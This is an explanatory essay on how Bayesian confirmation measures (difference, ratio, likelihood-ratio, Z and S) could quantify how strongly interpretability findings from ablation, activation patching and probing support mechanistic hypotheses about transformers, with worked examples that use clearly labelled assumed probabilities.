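# Measuring how strongly an interpretability finding supports a mechanistic hypothesis

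## What an interpretability finding is evidence for

Mechanistic interpretability research aims to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal computations. Engineers choose how a network learns, but the learning process sets its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers therefore experiment on trained networks by removing parts, swapping signals between runs, and checking what they can decode from the signals. They offer the results as support for a mechanistic hypothesis, a claim about what a part of the network computes and how that produces a behaviour.

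Bayesian confirmation theory, a field in the philosophy of science, uses probabilities to express how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. It takes into account how probable the hypothesis was before the result, and how much better the hypothesis predicts the result than its alternatives do. No published work appears to apply the theory's measures of support to interpretability claims. Calculations of this kind therefore have to combine measured probabilities with assumed ones, and it is important to distinguish the two.

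### Inside a transformer

Most current work concerns the transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the computation as a running sum. Each list passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it:

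list after the layer = list before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens in view, then adds information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the list at each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and the numbers the network computes along the way activations. Because each component only adds to the stream, one can split the final state into contributions from individual heads and MLPs, at least approximately (a rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum). A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is hypothesised to carry out a task.

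After its last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a prompt introduces John and Mary and then continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the natural completion is "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 means the network gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since e³ is about 20.

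Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. A component that favours names in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels out, and contributions to the difference add up roughly as contributions to the residual stream do. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend it, partly because it detects components that push against the right answer. A known weakness is that the difference rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. If a network starts out favouring the wrong name, an intervention that merely damages the network can weaken that preference and so improve the logit difference without doing anything useful.

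### Ablation, activation patching and probes

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring the change in behaviour. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. For example, if the logit difference fell from 4 to 1, the score would be 0.75. Their sufficiency score measures how much of the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces everything outside the chosen components. For a circuit, this is in effect a measure of faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour.

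Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The two prompts share their language, grammar and subject matter, so the experiment does not detect components that deal only with those. This makes patching more targeted than ablation, which disturbs everything the component does.

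Patching can run in two directions, and the result in one direction doesn't imply the result in the other. Denoising copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it, and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations the other way, and tests whether the activations they replace were necessary to maintain it.

A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, that a researcher fits to predict some property from the network's activations without altering them. For instance, the researcher might feed in thousands of names, record the activations at the last token of each, and fit a regression that predicts the person's year of birth.

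### The ladder of hypotheses

A result from any of these methods could support several hypotheses of different strength, and they form a kind of ladder:

- **Presence:** the activations contain the information.
- **Use:** the network's behaviour depends on that information, or on the component in question.
- **Role:** the component performs a particular operation.
- **Organisation:** the roles depend on one another in a particular way.

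The gaps between these rungs come from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares interpretability with neuroscience and proposes principles for moving from results to claims about mechanisms. Hu, Jiang and colleagues don't present the principles as a fixed sequence, and they expect researchers to return to earlier ones as results come in. They also warn that every inference depends on the measurement behind it, and that choosing to study neurons, heads or circuits is itself a hypothesis. The rungs are still a convenient way to ask what a given finding supports.

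Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted regression probes to predict birth year from the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, using 8,000 prompts about named people. A linear probe picks out a direction in activation space and predicts the year from an activation's position along it. An ordinary least-squares probe left 7% of the variance in birth year unexplained on the data used to fit it and 38% on held-out names, so it had overfitted but had still found real information about birth year in the activations.

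They then tested whether the model used that direction by replacing the position of one person's prompt along it with the value from someone born in another decade. If the model relied on the direction, its answer should have moved towards the other person's decade. The mean squared error, in decades, was 13.7, exactly the same as without the intervention. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, cut the error to 7.1.

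The failure has a simple mathematical source. Once the activations are broken into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance of the activations + penalty term)

Without a ridge penalty, a probe can give a very large weight to a direction along which the activations barely vary, because of a tiny covariance. Better prediction on held-out data doesn't rule this out. In a toy transformer in the same study, the ordinary probe beat the ridge probe about tenfold on held-out data, but interventions along its direction had almost no effect.

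The ridge result suggests that Llama-2-7B does use birth year, but along another direction. "The model uses birth year" and "the model uses the direction this probe found" are different hypotheses, and the probe's accuracy established neither. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. Relations between concepts were linearly decodable in four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the identified directions only weakly controlled its predictions.

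A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. One explanation is that this ability comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this explanation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablating the heads that scored highest for induction lowered accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples more than ablating random heads did. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that copying drives in-context learning.

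But heads with high induction scores also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task itself, and vice versa. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as from ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. So the original ablation had found heads that mattered, but copying was probably the wrong explanation of why they mattered for this behaviour. On a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

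**From role to organisation.** The best example of this step in Hu and colleagues comes from mice. While a mouse waits to make a trained movement, neurons in a motor region on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. Both sides therefore have a preparatory role, but three arrangements would fit this evidence. Each side might sustain its own activity, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. In a 2016 experiment, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity pattern recovered quickly afterwards. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. This favoured an arrangement in which the two sides are partly redundant and either can maintain the plan and restore the other. Recordings of the preparatory activity could not have distinguished these arrangements, however many neurons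 they covered.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same results for two different mechanisms in a transformer. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts the signal. Path patching, which lets a replaced activation reach only one chosen target, can distinguish them.

The direction of patching also affects what a result shows. If a later component needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. So if noising A has no effect, A could be irrelevant, or B could be enough without it.

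*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of what the strongest mechanistic claim requires. Roughly, a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network. Few findings come close to establishing this in full.

Papers tend to make claims on a higher rung than their methods reached. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a related ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactual claims about particular cases. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that 53.5% used wording open to a stronger reading than the method supports. Typical cases were a probing result reported as what a model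 "encodes" and a patching result reported as "the" circuit. Language models annotated the claims, and the figure drops to 47% when conventional phrases are read more leniently. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a measure of how many findings are wrong, which seems right, since a claim can be loosely worded even when the underlying hypothesis is true.

### Prior, posterior and likelihoods

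To calculate how strongly a finding supports a mechanistic hypothesis, let H be the hypothesis and E the finding. E must be an experiment's reported result, stated precisely enough to have a probability. For example, E could be "mean ablation of this head halves the logit difference on these prompts", but "the head matters" is too vague.

The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before taking the finding into account, and the posterior, P(H given E), is its probability afterwards. Two likelihoods connect them. P(E given H) is the probability of getting the finding if the hypothesis is true, and P(E given not-H) is the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false.

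Bayes' theorem gives the posterior as P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). Writing the same formula for not-H and dividing one by the other removes P(E), which leaves the odds form:

P(H given E) ÷ P(not-H given E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 0.5, P(E given H) is 0.9 and P(E given not-H) is 0.3. The prior odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1 and the posterior is 0.75. Equivalently, if 100 of 200 such hypotheses are true, the finding appears for 90 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones, so 90 of the 120 hypotheses with the finding are true. If the experiment had not produced the finding, the posterior odds would have been 0.1 to 0.7 and the probability would have dropped to 0.125.

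The ladder has a direct effect on these numbers. Each rung entails the ones below it, since a network cannot use information that isn't there, so a higher rung can never be more probable than a lower one. The likelihoods also change from rung to rung, because "not-H" covers different possibilities. Assume that some piece of information has a 0.4 chance of being absent from a layer, a 0.4 chance of being present but unused, and a 0.2 chance of being present and used. Assume also that a probe succeeds with probability 0.9 if the information is present, used or not, and 0.15 if it is absent. A successful probe then has these effects:

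| Hypothesis | Prior | P(E given H) | P(E given not-H) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| The network uses it | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.30 |

*All values are assumed for illustration or calculated from assumed values.*

The probe raises the probability that the network uses the information from 0.20 to 0.30, but only by making it less likely that the information is absent. If the information is present, the odds that the network uses it are 1 to 2 both before and after the probe. A finding can therefore support one rung without changing the probability of the next rung given the first.

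An intervention could change those odds. If swapping the information between inputs shifts the output with probability 0.8 when the network uses it and 0.1 when it does not, regardless of the probe result, then a shift has a likelihood ratio of 8. Observing one would raise the probability that the network uses the information from 0.30 to about 0.77.

### Final probability and increase in probability

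"The evidence strongly supports H" can mean either that H is very probable given the evidence or that the evidence made H much more probable than it was before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) calls the first notion firmness and the second relevance, and illustrates the difference with a test for a rare disease.

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test comes out positive for 99% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19.8 and raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 1.9%. The result is substantial evidence for the disease, even though the patient almost certainly doesn't have it. The probability that the patient is healthy falls from 99.9% to about 98.1%, so "healthy" remains very well confirmed in the firmness sense, although the result is evidence against it.

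An experiment can greatly raise the probability of an interpretability hypothesis and still leave it less probable than a hypothesis with little experimental support. Suppose a modest hypothesis, that some attention head in a given layer affects the logit difference, has an assumed prior of 0.9. A nearly uninformative experiment with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises its probability to about 0.92. A detailed hypothesis about what one head computes, and for which other heads, might start at 0.01, and an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise it to only about 0.17. Someone deciding whether to rely on a hypothesis needs the final probability, while someone judging what an experiment contributed needs the increase. Confirmation theorists have proposed several ways to measure that increase, including the difference, ratio and log-likelihood-ratio measures.

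## Three measures of support and where they disagree

The difference measure, D, is the most direct way to express how much a finding raised the probability of a hypothesis:

D = P(H given E) − P(H)

In the earlier example, a finding raised a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75, so D is 0.25. The ratio measure, R, divides the two probabilities instead of subtracting them:

R = log [P(H given E) ÷ P(H)]

For the same finding, the ratio inside the brackets is 1.5. The log-likelihood-ratio measure, L, compares how well H and its negation predict the finding:

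L = log [P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)]

In that example, the ratio is 3. Each measure is positive when the finding raises the probability of H, negative when the finding lowers it, and zero when the finding makes no difference. The logarithms turn multiplication into addition but don't change any ranking, so the tables below show the plain ratios, for which 1 is neutral.

For one hypothesis with a fixed prior, all three measures rank findings by the posterior probability they give the hypothesis. Subtracting the prior from each posterior, or dividing each posterior by the prior, doesn't change their order. The likelihood ratio L equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, and odds rise with probability, so L gives the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirement to rank findings this way "final probability" and treats it as a cornerstone of every probabilistic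 account of support.

If two groups test the same claim about the same attention head, all three measures rank their results in the same order, but they differ on how much stronger one result is than the other. From an assumed prior of 0.01, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a D of 0.08, and one with a likelihood ratio of 30 gives a D of 0.22, nearly three times as much. The second finding's L is only about one and a half times the first's, because L uses logarithms.

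The measures can rank findings differently when the findings involve different hypotheses, different priors or different stages of an inquiry. Interpretability researchers often make such comparisons, for example between a probing result about one feature and a patching result about a whole circuit. Three cases illustrate the disagreement. In A, the hypothesis is initially as likely to be true as false, and it passes a test that false hypotheses often pass. In B, a detailed and initially unlikely hypothesis passes a fairly specific test. In C, a hypothesis that was already somewhat likely passes a very specific test.

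| Case | Prior | P(E given H) | P(E given not-H) | Posterior | D | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 23 | 30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 1.65 | 90 |

*The priors and likelihoods are assumptions for illustration, and the other columns follow from them.*

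Which of the three results is the strongest evidence depends on the measure. From strongest to weakest, the order is C, A, B on D; B, C, A on R; and C, B, A on L. Much of this disagreement arises because the prior limits how high D and R can go, while L has no ceiling. C's prior of 0.6 cannot rise by more than 0.4 or by a factor of more than 1.67, so C scores close to the maximum for its prior on both D and R, but its R is still far below B's.

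### The principle behind each measure

Vincenzo Crupi, Nick Chater, Katya Tentori and others have identified the principles that separate the measures. The theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia assumes that support depends only on the joint probabilities of H and E, and that the final-probability requirement holds. Adding one more principle then fully determines how cases rank by support, and each measure follows from a different principle.

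The principle for D is that, when H1 and H2 cannot both be true, a finding supports "H1 or H2" more than it supports H1 if and only if it raises the probability of H2. D satisfies this because the increases in probability add up. Suppose H1 is the claim that head 3 alone moves a name to the end of the sentence, and H2 is the claim that head 7 alone does. If a finding raises the probability of H1 from 0.2 to 0.5 and of H2 from 0.2 to 0.3, D is 0.3 for H1 and 0.4 for "H1 or H2". The plain ratio violates the principle because it is 2.5 for H1 but only 2 for "H1 or H2", even though both H1 and H2 became more probable.

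R follows from the law of likelihood, which says that a finding supports H1 more than H2 exactly when the finding is more probable given H1. By Bayes' theorem, R is the logarithm of P(E given H) ÷ P(E), and P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, so the comparison doesn't depend on the priors. Roche gives an example in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination* that makes this look odd. A deck of 10,000 cards contains 99 diamond face cards, one heart face card and 9,900 black cards that aren't face cards. Someone draws a face card. The probability that it is a diamond rises from about 0.01 to 0.99, and the probability that it is a heart rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. A face card was certain under either hypothesis, so R is log 100 for both. D is 0.98 for the diamond and 0.01 for the heart, and the likelihood ratios are 9,901 and 101.

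L follows from modularity. Modularity requires that if two findings are independent of each other both when H is true and when H is false, learning one doesn't change how strongly the other supports H. To see how much this matters, assume a prior of 0.01 and a sequence of three findings, independent in this sense, each with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Finding | Posterior afterwards | D | Posterior ÷ previous probability | Likelihood ratio |
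|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | 0.08 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.41 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Third | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 10 |

*The prior and the likelihood ratios are assumptions for illustration, and the other columns follow from them.*

All three measures are additive in a weaker sense. The support from the whole sequence equals the sum of the support at each step, provided each step starts from the probability that the last one left. The D values sum to 0.90, the rise from 0.01 to 0.91. This weaker additivity fixes the exact formulas, including the logarithms in R and L. But L is the only measure on which a finding's share stays the same when the order changes. If three laboratories each ran one of these experiments, D would give the first to publish about a fifth of the credit it gave either of the others. This fairly describes how readers' opinions changed, since the hypothesis was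 still improbable after one finding, but it makes little sense as a judgement of the experiments, because they were equally good.

Independence is a strong assumption here. Two patching experiments that use the same prompts and metric may share a flaw, and a flaw that produced one spurious result would probably produce the other. Suppose that, if the findings were independent, the second would appear with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.09 if H is false, giving a likelihood ratio of 10. If the shared flaw raises the 0.09 to 0.6 once the first finding has been observed, the ratio drops to 1.5. L accounts for this correctly only if someone notices the dependence and estimates it.

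### Arguments for D, R and L

Philosophers have often tried to choose between measures using pairs of cases in which one piece of evidence seems obviously stronger. *Measuring Confirmation* (Christensen, 1999) gives two such pairs that favour different measures. In the first, raising a probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred seems far more significant than raising it from 0.26 to 0.27. R is much higher for the first change, while D is practically the same for both. In the second pair, going from 0.1 to 0.9 seems much more impressive than going from 0.0001 to 0.001. D is higher for the larger change, but the plain ratio is slightly higher for the smaller one (10 against 9).

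L happens to match intuition on both pairs. The likelihood ratios are about 10 million versus 1.05 for the first pair, and 10 versus 81 for the second. But Roche constructs a case where L conflicts with intuition. Evidence of a structural flaw raises the probability that a plane will crash from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and a weather report raises the probability that a soldier will die on a mission from 0.01 to 0.99. The weather report seems much stronger evidence for its hypothesis. D also ranks it higher, but R and L both rank the structural flaw higher, with likelihood ratios of about 10 million for the flaw and 9,801 for the weather report. More examples of this sort seem unlikely to settle which measure is best.

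Peter Milne argued in 1996 that R was the "one true measure of confirmation". The main argument for R is that it satisfies the law of likelihood. This fits the likelihoodist school of statistics, which holds that data bear on hypotheses only through how well each hypothesis predicts them. R is also practical for interpretability because the difference between the R scores of two named mechanisms is the logarithm of P(E given H1) ÷ P(E given H2). Researchers can therefore compare the two without estimating how probable the finding would be under every other mechanism the network might contain, which is usually the hardest quantity to know.

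R does poorly on other tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports some consensus that the objections to it are compelling. One problem is that, on R, evidence can support H much less strongly than it counts against not-H, whereas on D and L the two strengths are always equal. In case C above, the probability of H rises by a factor of only 1.65, while the probability of not-H falls by a factor of 54. On R, the same evidence is therefore weak support for H but very strong evidence against not-H.

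Another problem is that R gives the same value to E's support for H and H's support for E. Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, argue that several symmetries of this kind fail in general. A jack drawn from a standard pack must be a face card, but a face card has only a one in three chance of being a jack. Being a jack is surely better evidence for being a face card than the other way round, yet the plain ratio is 4.3 in both directions. R also gives H no more support than it gives H combined with an irrelevant claim.

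The statistician I. J. Good favoured L, and called the likelihood ratio the Bayes factor and its logarithm the weight of evidence. People who disagree about the prior can still agree about L, so an experimenter can report a likelihood ratio and let readers combine it with their own priors. This works less well when not-H covers many different mechanisms, because P(E given not-H) then depends on how probable each mechanism is.

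José Zalabardo has defended L by pointing to false positives. Suppose most people with asthma wheeze, and the same share of people with lung cancer lose weight, but wheezing is much rarer among people without asthma than weight loss is among people without lung cancer. Zalabardo's view is that wheezing then supports asthma more than weight loss supports lung cancer, whatever the priors. L always gives this result and R doesn't. Roche replies with two hypotheses that both predict their evidence with certainty:

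| | Prior | P(E given not-H) | D | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.99 | 0.000005 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 200,000 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.95 | 20.1 | 100,000 |

*The probabilities are stipulated in Roche's example, not measured.*

The first piece of evidence has half the false-positive rate of the second, but it only slightly raised the probability of a hypothesis that was already nearly certain. The second made an improbable hypothesis almost certain. It is not obvious that the first should count as stronger support.

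Roche argues that D and R measure an increase in probability, while L measures discrimination, or how well the evidence separates H from not-H. Someone building a medical test wants discrimination. If two tests never miss the disease, the one that wrongly flags one healthy person in 20 is better than the one that wrongly flags one in 10, however common the disease is. I think the distinction carries over well to interpretability, where a patching protocol is a test that a researcher may apply to hundreds of heads, and the quality of the protocol is a separate question from how much one result changes the probability of one hypothesis.

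Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, gives a different argument for L. Most of this debate concerns rankings, which show only that one finding is stronger than another. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, the size of a gap is also meaningful, so the step from 10 to 15 degrees equals the step from 20 to 25. Vassend argues that if a measure of support has to be at least an interval scale, the conditions that naturally follow leave L as the only good candidate. This matters to anyone who wants to say how much more one experiment contributed than another.

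Franz Huber has argued for D. He holds that we assess theories to find ones that are both true and informative, where a hypothesis is more informative the more possibilities it excludes. A simple measure of informativeness is P(not-H), so a hypothesis with a low prior is informative. Under Huber's continuity requirement, if one hypothesis is more informative than another by some margin and their posteriors are close enough, the more informative one should receive more support. D and R meet this requirement, but L does not.

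Two claims from the ladder of mechanistic hypotheses show how D and L can disagree. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of "the activations contain this information" from 0.8 to 0.99999, and that of "this head performs this operation on it" from 0.1 to 0.999. A researcher would be practically certain of both, and the second claim is far more informative. D is 0.2 for the first claim and 0.9 for the second. The likelihood ratios are about 25,000 and 9,000, so L is higher for the less informative claim because its final probability is about 0.001 higher. Interpretability hypotheses rarely come close to this certainty, though, so this weakness of L may not matter much in practice.

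### Z and the analogy with logic

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, proposed another measure, Z. When a finding raises the probability of H,

Z = [P(H given E) − P(H)] ÷ [1 − P(H)]

When a finding lowers the probability of H, the denominator is P(H) instead. Z is therefore how far the probability moved towards 1 or 0, as a fraction of how far it could have moved in that direction. Z is 0.50 for case A, 0.22 for case B and 0.98 for case C.

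Crupi and colleagues took seven existing measures, including D and R, and divided each by the value it takes when the evidence proves the hypothesis, or by the size of the value it takes when the evidence refutes it. All seven turned into Z. Their wider aim was a measure that extends ordinary logic to uncertain reasoning, with proof as the strongest possible support and refutation as the strongest possible evidence against. They also wanted the symmetries of logic to carry over. Refutation works in both directions, since being an ace rules out being a face card and being a face card rules out being an ace, but implication does not, since a jack must be a face card but a face card need not be a jack. Z reproduces this whole pattern, and none of the eight measures they compared it with does, including L.

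They also used four cases in which the probability of a hypothesis rises from 0.02 to 0.32, from 0.15 to 0.48, from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.70 to 0.98. The eight older measures rank these cases in eight different ways. R ranks them in the order listed, and Z ranks them in the reverse order. Even if one rejects Z, the choice of measure makes a large difference to the ranking.

An earlier experiment by Tentori and colleagues provides some evidence about which measure is closest to untrained judgement. Each of 26 participants faced an urn that was equally likely to contain 30 black and 10 white balls or 15 black and 25 white. They watched ten draws, without replacement, and after each one rated how much it supported each possibility. Z correlated best with the ratings, at about 0.76 for one urn and 0.78 for the other. L was close behind, at 0.74 and 0.75, and the difference was statistically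 reliable for only one of the urns. D correlated at 0.57 and 0.59. The posterior alone correlated at 0.49 and 0.51, so the participants were evidently rating something other than how probable each urn had become. The experiment tested only how people judge evidence from urns, and scientists might have good reason to judge differently.

Z is awkward for adding up the support from a research programme, because it is higher for later findings than for equally good earlier ones. In the sequence of three equally good findings above, Z is 0.08 for the first, 0.45 for the second and 0.82 for the third, because less doubt remains each time.

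### Measure sensitivity

The choice of measure matters because the conclusions people draw often depend on it, as Branden Fitelson showed in 1999. He examined seven well-known arguments in confirmation theory and found that many are valid on some measures and invalid on others. Their proponents usually hadn't said which measure they were using. This problem is called measure sensitivity. All seven arguments worked on D, which made it look safe, but Fitelson found no compelling reason in the literature to prefer D to L.

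*The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (Brössel, 2013) shows that D is also open to objection. It considers nine measures and adds two arguments that rely on Huber's continuity requirement and on a requirement that Fitelson calls logicality. Under logicality, evidence that proves a hypothesis gives it maximum support, and evidence that refutes it gives it minimum support. L and Z satisfy logicality but violate continuity, while D and R do the opposite.

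No measure can satisfy both Logicality and Continuity. Suppose a card turns out to be a jack. This proves that it is a face card, which had a prior of 0.23, and that it is not an ace, which had a prior of 0.92. Logicality requires both hypotheses to receive the same, maximum support. Continuity requires "face card" to receive more, because it is more informative and the two are now equally certain. Anyone who insists on a single correct measure therefore has to give up at least one of these arguments. Brössel thinks that D and L keep the most.

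The alternative is pluralism, the view that the measures quantify different things. Alan Hájek and James Joyce say they may capture "distinct, complementary notions of evidential support". Christensen compares the case to asking how much financial support a politician gets from an interest group. One could report the number of dollars, the group's share of the politician's funds, or whether the campaign would have survived without the group's money, and none of these is the only correct answer.

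Brössel finds pluralism attractive but argues that pluralists need to show that science requires more than one notion of support, and that they need some way to exclude measures that capture nothing important. Otherwise an author could pick whichever measure makes a result look best.

I think the pluralist answer is right for interpretability, and the choice of measure depends on the question. D suits a reader who wants to know how much a finding should have changed their opinion of one hypothesis. L is better for judging an experimental method or reporting a result to people with different priors, and R is most useful for comparing two named mechanisms. Anyone who claims that one finding supports its hypothesis more strongly than another finding supports a different hypothesis should either show that this holds on all three measures or give a reason for using just one.

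### Findings that were already known

The calculations so far treat E as uncertain until an experiment reveals it. But researchers often propose a mechanism to explain a result that is already known. If E is certain, P(E) is 1 and P(H given E) equals P(H), so D and R are both zero. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. When Einstein proposed general relativity, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, but most physicists still regarded the shift as compelling evidence for Einstein's theory.

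Christensen shows that the problem can arise without certainty about E, because support fades gradually as E becomes more probable. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight. Let H be "the number is odd" and E be "the number is 1, 2 or 3". The probability of H given E is 2/3, so D is 0.17, and the likelihood ratio is 2. Now suppose a fairly reliable report raises the probability of E to 0.99. The probability of H rises to 0.663, so D drops to 0.003 and the likelihood ratio to about 1.015, even though the connection between low numbers and odd numbers hasn't changed.

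A high P(E) can also limit L. Suppose P(E) is 0.99 and P(H) is 0.75. Since 0.99 must equal 0.75 × P(E given H) + 0.25 × P(E given not-H), P(E given not-H) is at least 0.96, even if H predicts E with certainty. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed about 1.04.

Christensen's remedy is the measure S:

S = P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)

S equals D divided by P(not-E), so it scales D up to correct for how little E's probability can still rise. In the die example, S is 1/3 both before and after the report. Christensen describes S as combining the support H already gets from E with the further support H would get if E became certain.

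Ellery Eells and Fitelson replied in 2000 that S violates the final-probability requirement, and Brössel's comparison confirms this. For example, if H has a prior probability of 0.5, one possible finding might have probability 0.1 and raise the probability of H to 0.9, while another might have probability 0.5 and raise it to 0.8. Every other measure discussed here ranks the first finding higher. But S is 0.44 for the first and 0.6 for the second, because the absence of the second finding would have counted heavily against H. That seems a serious fault in a measure of how much an actual finding contributed.

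Christensen also found a problem with S. In his example, a man thinks the probability that deer live in a wood is 0.5. Droppings at one spot and a shed antler at another would each be good evidence, with S at about 0.5. When he finds the droppings, he becomes almost certain that deer live there, so S for the antler falls close to zero. Once he finds the antler too, S for the droppings also falls close to zero, even though both finds are excellent evidence. Christensen concludes that people distinguish specific evidence from background knowledge when they judge support, and that no measure calculated purely from someone's current degrees of belief can reproduce the distinction.

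If we instead credit E with the difference it made when it was first discovered, the credit again depends on the order of discovery. The man's antler made almost no difference because the droppings came first. We could also ask how much E would raise the probability of H for someone who didn't yet know E, but there may be no definite fact about what that person would believe.

A more workable approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia associates with objective Bayesians, takes the likelihoods from the hypotheses themselves. The probability of an ablation result if a given mechanism exists doesn't depend on whether anyone has run the ablation. Experiments can sometimes estimate the probability of the finding without the mechanism, by applying the same method to networks that lack it and counting how often the finding appears. That frequency doesn't change when the original result becomes well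 known. L compares these two likelihoods, and D and R can be calculated from them using a prior that doesn't take the finding into account.

If researchers adjust the details of a proposed circuit until it predicts a known ablation result, P(E given H) will be close to 1 however wrong the circuit is. By contrast, Einstein stressed that general relativity gave Mercury's orbit without any special additional assumptions. Bayesians penalise tailoring through the prior, since each extra assumption makes the hypothesis less probable and a circuit with many arbitrary details therefore starts with a low prior. L leaves this penalty out, so a high L for an explanation proposed after the result can be misleading unless the prior is reported with it.

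### Whether the measures serve a purpose

Brössel and Huber (2014), in *Bayesian Confirmation*, raise the more basic objection that Bayesian measures of support are "a means with no end". They think the main purpose of such a measure is to determine how worthy of belief a hypothesis is. But the probabilities used to calculate it are already someone's degrees of belief, or the degrees of belief that person ought to have. Once those are settled, the measure adds nothing. Some philosophers have proposed a separate probability function for evidential support, independent of anyone's beliefs. Brössel and Huber reply that its defenders haven't given enough reason to think it exists.

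The objection seems correct about what one person should believe, since the posterior settles that and D, R and L cannot improve on it. It has less force when one person reports evidence to another, because a reader who accepts the experimenter's likelihoods can apply them to a different prior and reach a different posterior. The measures also show whether a high posterior came from the evidence or from the prior. Two hypotheses might both have a posterior of 0.9, one because three experiments raised it from 0.01 and the other because everybody already believed it, and researchers deciding what to test next would want to know the difference.

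Brössel and Huber do find one possible use, in choosing experiments. They measure the effect of a possible outcome with a formula that ranks evidence as L does:

F = [P(E given H) − P(E given not-H)] ÷ [P(E given H) + P(E given not-H)]

To compare two experiments, one can calculate the size of F for each possible outcome, weight it by the probability of that outcome, and add the results. Using the size of F counts a result as useful whether it supports H or counts against it. Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.5, and an ablation would produce a finding with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. The finding then has a probability of 0.6. The size of F is 0.5 if it appears and 0.75 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.6. If the corresponding probabilities for a patching experiment are 0.8 and 0.1, its expected value is 0.7. The patching experiment is the better choice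 if both require the same resources.

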